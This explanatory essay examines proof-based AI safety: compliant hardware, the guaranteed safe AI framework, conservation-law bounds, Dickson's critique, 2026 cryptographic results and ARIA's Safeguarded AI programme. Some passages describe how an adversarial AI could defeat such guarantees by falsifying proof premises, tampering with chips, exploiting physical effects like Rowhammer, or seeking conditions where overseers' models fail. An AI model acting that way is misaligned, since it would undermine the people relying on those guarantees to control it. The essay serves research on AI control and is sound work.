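$$A \Rightarrow \text{safe}$$

Even if the implication is valid, an AI can look for a way to make $A$ false, so the value of the proof depends on how hard that is.

### Compliant hardware and perpetual motion

Tegmark and Omohundro call the guarantees of compliant hardware "analogous to immutable laws of physics". They say such hardware could not run unproved code, just as the universe could not contain a perpetual motion machine.

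The comparison overstates what hardware can guarantee. Nobody has to build or guard energy conservation. A saboteur with unlimited tools still couldn't make a perpetual motion machine, but could replace a chip or damage the circuit that checks proofs. The chip's ability to block code without a valid proof depends on the laws of physics and on the chip being intact and correctly built. Energy conservation also applies to every machine, while a compliant chip controls only the code it runs, so Tegmark and Omohundro need a worldwide standard that covers all powerful hardware.

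Tegmark and Omohundro discuss many of these weaknesses as problems for future research. An adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware. Someone in a chip factory could add a hidden capacitor that opens a back door after a rare instruction charges it enough. A proof about the intended circuit wouldn't reveal the capacitor, because that circuit doesn't contain it. They propose protected factories, and chips that erase their secret keys when sensors detect tampering. Because an attacker might also fool the sensors, they want several sensors that can check one another.

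Even an intact chip can behave in ways that its logical design doesn't describe. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row, which the program never writes to. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that attackers have already defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The laws of physics still hold during such an attack, but the proof relied on too simple a description of the chip.

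### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed a more general framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check. The result may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

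For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the roads, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and the specification would be a set of driving rules. Monitors would check that the car stays in conditions the model covers. If the car left those conditions, a simpler backup system would take over, because the car can't just switch itself off in the middle of a motorway.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

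| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A simulator that a machine has learned and nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people test against scientific models |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
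| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

They rank specifications and verifiers in a similar way. The highest level of specification would encode everything people might want in every situation, and nobody knows how to write one. Verifiers range from those that give no quantitative guarantee to those that produce a proof short enough for a person to read.

A sound abstraction leaves out detail without leaving out any possibility. Let $x$ be the complete physical state of a system, $f(x)$ its state one step later, and $a(x)$ the set of simplified descriptions that fit $x$. For any set of descriptions, the model $g$ gives all those that could come next. Leaving probabilities aside, the model is sound if

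$$a(f(x)) \subseteq g(a(x))\quad\text{for every state } x$$

A sound model always includes what really happens next among its possibilities. A model that predicts a room's temperature to within one degree can be sound, but one that predicts exactly 20.3 degrees is unsound if the room sometimes reaches 20.4. If a sound model marks every harmful state as harmful, and no sequence of steps in the model leads to a state marked harmful, then no real sequence leads to harm.

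The main obstacle to Level 4 is the enormous amount of computing needed to build and verify such models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stacking approximations, as physicists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and the molecules as atoms. Each layer would need its own proof of soundness.

Level 5 doesn't describe the world. A proof that a program always sorts numbers correctly is an example, because it concerns only the program's input and output. A rule against injuring people can't take this form, since the injury happens in the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect real systems to mix levels. A system might use Level 5 for a sensor and a much weaker model for people. The model of a person could be a list of everything the person might do, with no probabilities, and the verifier would have to show that the AI is safe in each case.

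### Where a conservation law fits

A proof based on a conservation law comes between Levels 4 and 5. A Level 4 proof covers only the dynamics $f$ that known physics gives, and a Level 5 proof covers every possible $f$. A conservation-based proof covers every $f$ that conserves some quantity $C$, including one with an unknown force that obeys the law. For an isolated system, this means

$$C(f(x)) = C(x)\quad\text{for every state } x$$

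Two short arguments show which specifications such a proof can establish. Suppose the system starts in the state $x_0$, and some harmful state $h$ has the same value of $C$. One possible dynamics swaps $x_0$ and $h$ and leaves every other state alone. It conserves $C$, yet it leads directly to harm, so no proof from this conservation law alone can rule out $h$. But if no harmful state has the same value as $x_0$, the system can never reach one. The law alone therefore proves safety exactly when

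$$C(h) \ne C(x_0)\quad\text{for every harmful state } h$$

If the quantity can't be negative, can flow out freely, and can flow in up to a total of $b$, then every harmful state must have a value greater than $C(x_0)+b$.

For a DNA synthesiser, conservation of chemical elements can prove only a limit on how much DNA the machine makes. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms but don't change how many there are of each element. Phosphorus makes up about a tenth of the mass of DNA, so a machine with one microgram of phosphorus can make at most about 10 micrograms of DNA. This holds whatever software and reactions the machine uses, as long as it can't cause nuclear reactions.

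Two DNA sequences with the same letters in a different order contain the same number of each kind of atom, so counting atoms cannot distinguish the smallpox virus's genome from a harmless sequence made by rearranging its letters. Ten micrograms of DNA is enough for about 50 billion copies of that genome.

Adding more laws reduces the number of possible dynamics and allows more kinds of specification. For example, the limit on signal speed lets us prove that an action in one place can't affect another place before a certain time. Adding all of known physics gives a Level 4 model. At that level, the specification can include almost anything, but the proof no longer accounts for unknown forces.

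Dalrymple and colleagues discuss another reason for caution, Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The amount of DNA or energy an AI can use is easy to limit and may usually correlate with the amount of harm. But an AI that optimises hard for a goal might find a very harmful way to use the amount it has.

### Staying where physics is accurate

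Physicists don't have a complete theory of quantum gravity, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's AI systems don't need one. They propose that a Level 4 specification should also require the system to stay within the domain where current theories are known to be accurate. At each step inside that domain, the theories correctly predict the next step, and the proof shows that the next step is inside the domain too. The proof is therefore not circular, even though it uses the theories to show that the system never leaves their domain.

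It is harder to know where the domain ends. Radium salt was outside the domain of the chemistry of 1890 even at room temperature.

Omohundro cites Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience, at energies below about $10^{11}$ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. The largest particle accelerator exceeds Carroll's limit about a hundredfold, so a Level 4 specification would have to keep the AI away from that accelerator.

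*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". New theories have usually changed predictions very little in conditions where the old theories had been carefully tested. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics. A proof that leaves a margin for error could therefore survive a revision of physics, but one that depends on an exact equality might not.

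Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to include doubts about the world model in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for $n$ steps according to the model. The AI is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With one step per second and $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the guarantee is 92 percent for a day but practically zero for a year. A 99 percent guarantee for a year requires $\epsilon$ to be about one in three billion. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest short deployments, after which the AI would need a new proof to continue.

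The formula assumes that $\epsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If we know only the overall chance of an error at each step, and the errors may depend on each other in any way, the guarantee falls to $1-n\epsilon$. The difference is small when $n\epsilon$ is small.

The formula suits a sensor better than a law of physics. A sensor can wear out at any moment, so the risk builds up over time. Energy conservation doesn't get a new chance to fail every second. If $p$ is the probability that the law is wrong under the relevant conditions, the guarantee becomes

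$$(1-p)(1-\epsilon)^n$$

and $p$ counts only once, however long the system runs. This is a real advantage of premises from physics. But no constant $\epsilon$ describes an AI that searches for situations where its overseers' model is wrong.

### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals on grounds drawn from applied mathematics and engineering. His most basic objection is that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used formal verification to check its landing software. This verification covered bugs in the code, but not a faulty transistor or the landing as a whole. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

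He also thinks that the most serious harms are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data on the body's initial state, and mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

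A valid proof about a machine is useful only if the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson expects that confirming this would require continuous physical inspections.

Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He pointed out that engineering disciplines already have formal models based on fundamental physics. He also described a narrower goal than the one Dickson had attributed to him. He wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, which doesn't require proving that a brain-like system always behaves well.

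Another defender said that Dickson had made the DNA problem harder than it needs to be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesisers that can't make *certain* pathogens, and checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating a body. This is a good reply for known pathogens, but Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harm stays below a set limit. A new sequence won't be on any list, so verifying it does require the biology that Dickson considers out of reach.

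An enthusiast for proof-carrying code pointed out in the same debate that software has a similar problem. Engineers could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is far harder to prove that the program's ordinary-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would have to include that database.

Dickson seems right about specifications that mention harm, but his objections about complexity and data largely don't apply to physical bounds. The limit on DNA can be calculated from the amount of phosphorus alone, without a model of the chemistry. His objection about symbols still applies, because somebody has to check that the machine contains only one microgram of phosphorus.

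One part of the debate has moved in Omohundro's favour. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs of major new results. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he expected the difficulty to remain in the models and specifications.

### Assumptions that an adversary might break

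Physicists explain how large collections of particles behave by adding statistical assumptions to the fundamental laws, such as molecular chaos, the assumption that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated just before they collide. Omohundro would include such assumptions as axioms. But he warned that a powerful AI might control matter precisely enough to violate them, though he didn't think this was likely.

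Physicists have done something similar on a small scale. In 1950 Erwin Hahn studied the spins of atomic nuclei after a radio pulse had set them turning together. The spins soon drifted out of step and their combined signal disappeared, so their order seemed lost. But it had survived in the detailed arrangement of the spins, and a second pulse brought the signal back.

Conservation laws are safer in this respect because they hold for every arrangement of the particles, not just typical ones. Omohundro's worry applies more to limits that depend on the second law of thermodynamics, such as Landauer's limit on erasing information.

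He would also like to measure precisely how confident we are in symmetries, such as those under shifts in time and space, and in conservation laws, such as those for energy, momentum and lepton number. He admits that it is strange to give a probability to a law that is simply true or false. Conservation of lepton number also deserves less confidence than the other laws he lists, since it probably comes from an accidental symmetry.

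A safety proof can partly avoid this problem by using the largest violation that experiments allow. Suppose the law could fail by at most $\delta$ in each step. After $n$ steps, with a total inflow of at most $b$, the quantity satisfies

$$C(x_n) \le C(x_0) + b + n\delta$$

The proof still works if every harmful state has a value above this limit. For most conservation laws, experiments have shown that $\delta$ is extremely small, so it hardly matters whether the law is exact. But these results apply only to the conditions tested, and an adversary may be able to create others.

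### Physical and computational assumptions

Most cryptography relies on the belief that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. Provable contracts depend on such beliefs when they check digital signatures, as do location checks that identify a chip by its secret key. Two events in 2026 showed how these beliefs can fail.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. We are given a list of conditions on $n$ variables, each condition involving three of them, and have to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies the whole list. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for this problem takes time

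$$2^{cn}$$

In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes this, with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that, apart from less important factors, its running time is

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation of ETH, which an internal AI model discovered. According to Cook (2026), a simpler one had appeared by late November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

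The practical effect is small, because the new exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. If we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore the hidden constant, the exponent for a million variables is still about $0.97n$. It doesn't fall to $0.5n$ until $n$ reaches about $10^{77}$.

The effect on proofs was larger. Researchers had shown that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Those implications are still valid, but the hypothesis is false, so they no longer show that any of these problems is hard. The problems may well still be hard. For example, the new algorithm gives no faster way to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

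The second event concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher, and cost about $100,000. HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but two years of expert review hadn't settled whether such a symmetry could be found. The model found one.

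For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and no products were using HAWK. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that its designers withdrew it from the competition.

In a benchmark described by The Hacker News (2026), each of five AI models also broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder of two groups. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, has resisted attack better. Anthropic's model sped up the best attack on a weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still needs about $2^{105}$ chosen messages and doesn't work on the full cipher.

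A hardness assumption can fail because somebody thinks of a better algorithm, without any new experiment or equipment, so it becomes less reliable as AI gets better at mathematics. A more intelligent AI can't change a law of physics. At most it could discover that the law was never exact or find conditions in which it fails, and experiments limit how large such a failure can be under ordinary conditions. A well-tested conservation law is therefore a better premise for a proof that has to hold against a very capable AI.

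Most practical designs, including location checks for chips, rely on both physical laws and assumptions that certain computations are hard. Some cryptography, such as bit commitment between two distant sites, doesn't need the hardness assumptions.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs the largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. Dalrymple started the programme and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. Work began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027.

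The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. ARIA has since changed the plan twice.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million to software tools for building models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities soon. The agency later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, but it let existing projects finish.

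In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA doesn't cite Dickson's objections as a reason, but the programme now concentrates on software, where the world model is easiest to write and formal verification has a good record. Ammann points to an American programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, such as a helicopter.

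ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further deadline for proposals on 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) says the aim is to prove that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification", and acknowledges that this addresses only attacks through software and networks.

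Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. Anyone who receives a proof will also need good reason to believe that it applies to their system. The programme is funding research on both problems. It still lists power grids and medical devices as possible later applications. In May, Ammann had not decided whether to open another funding call in 2027.
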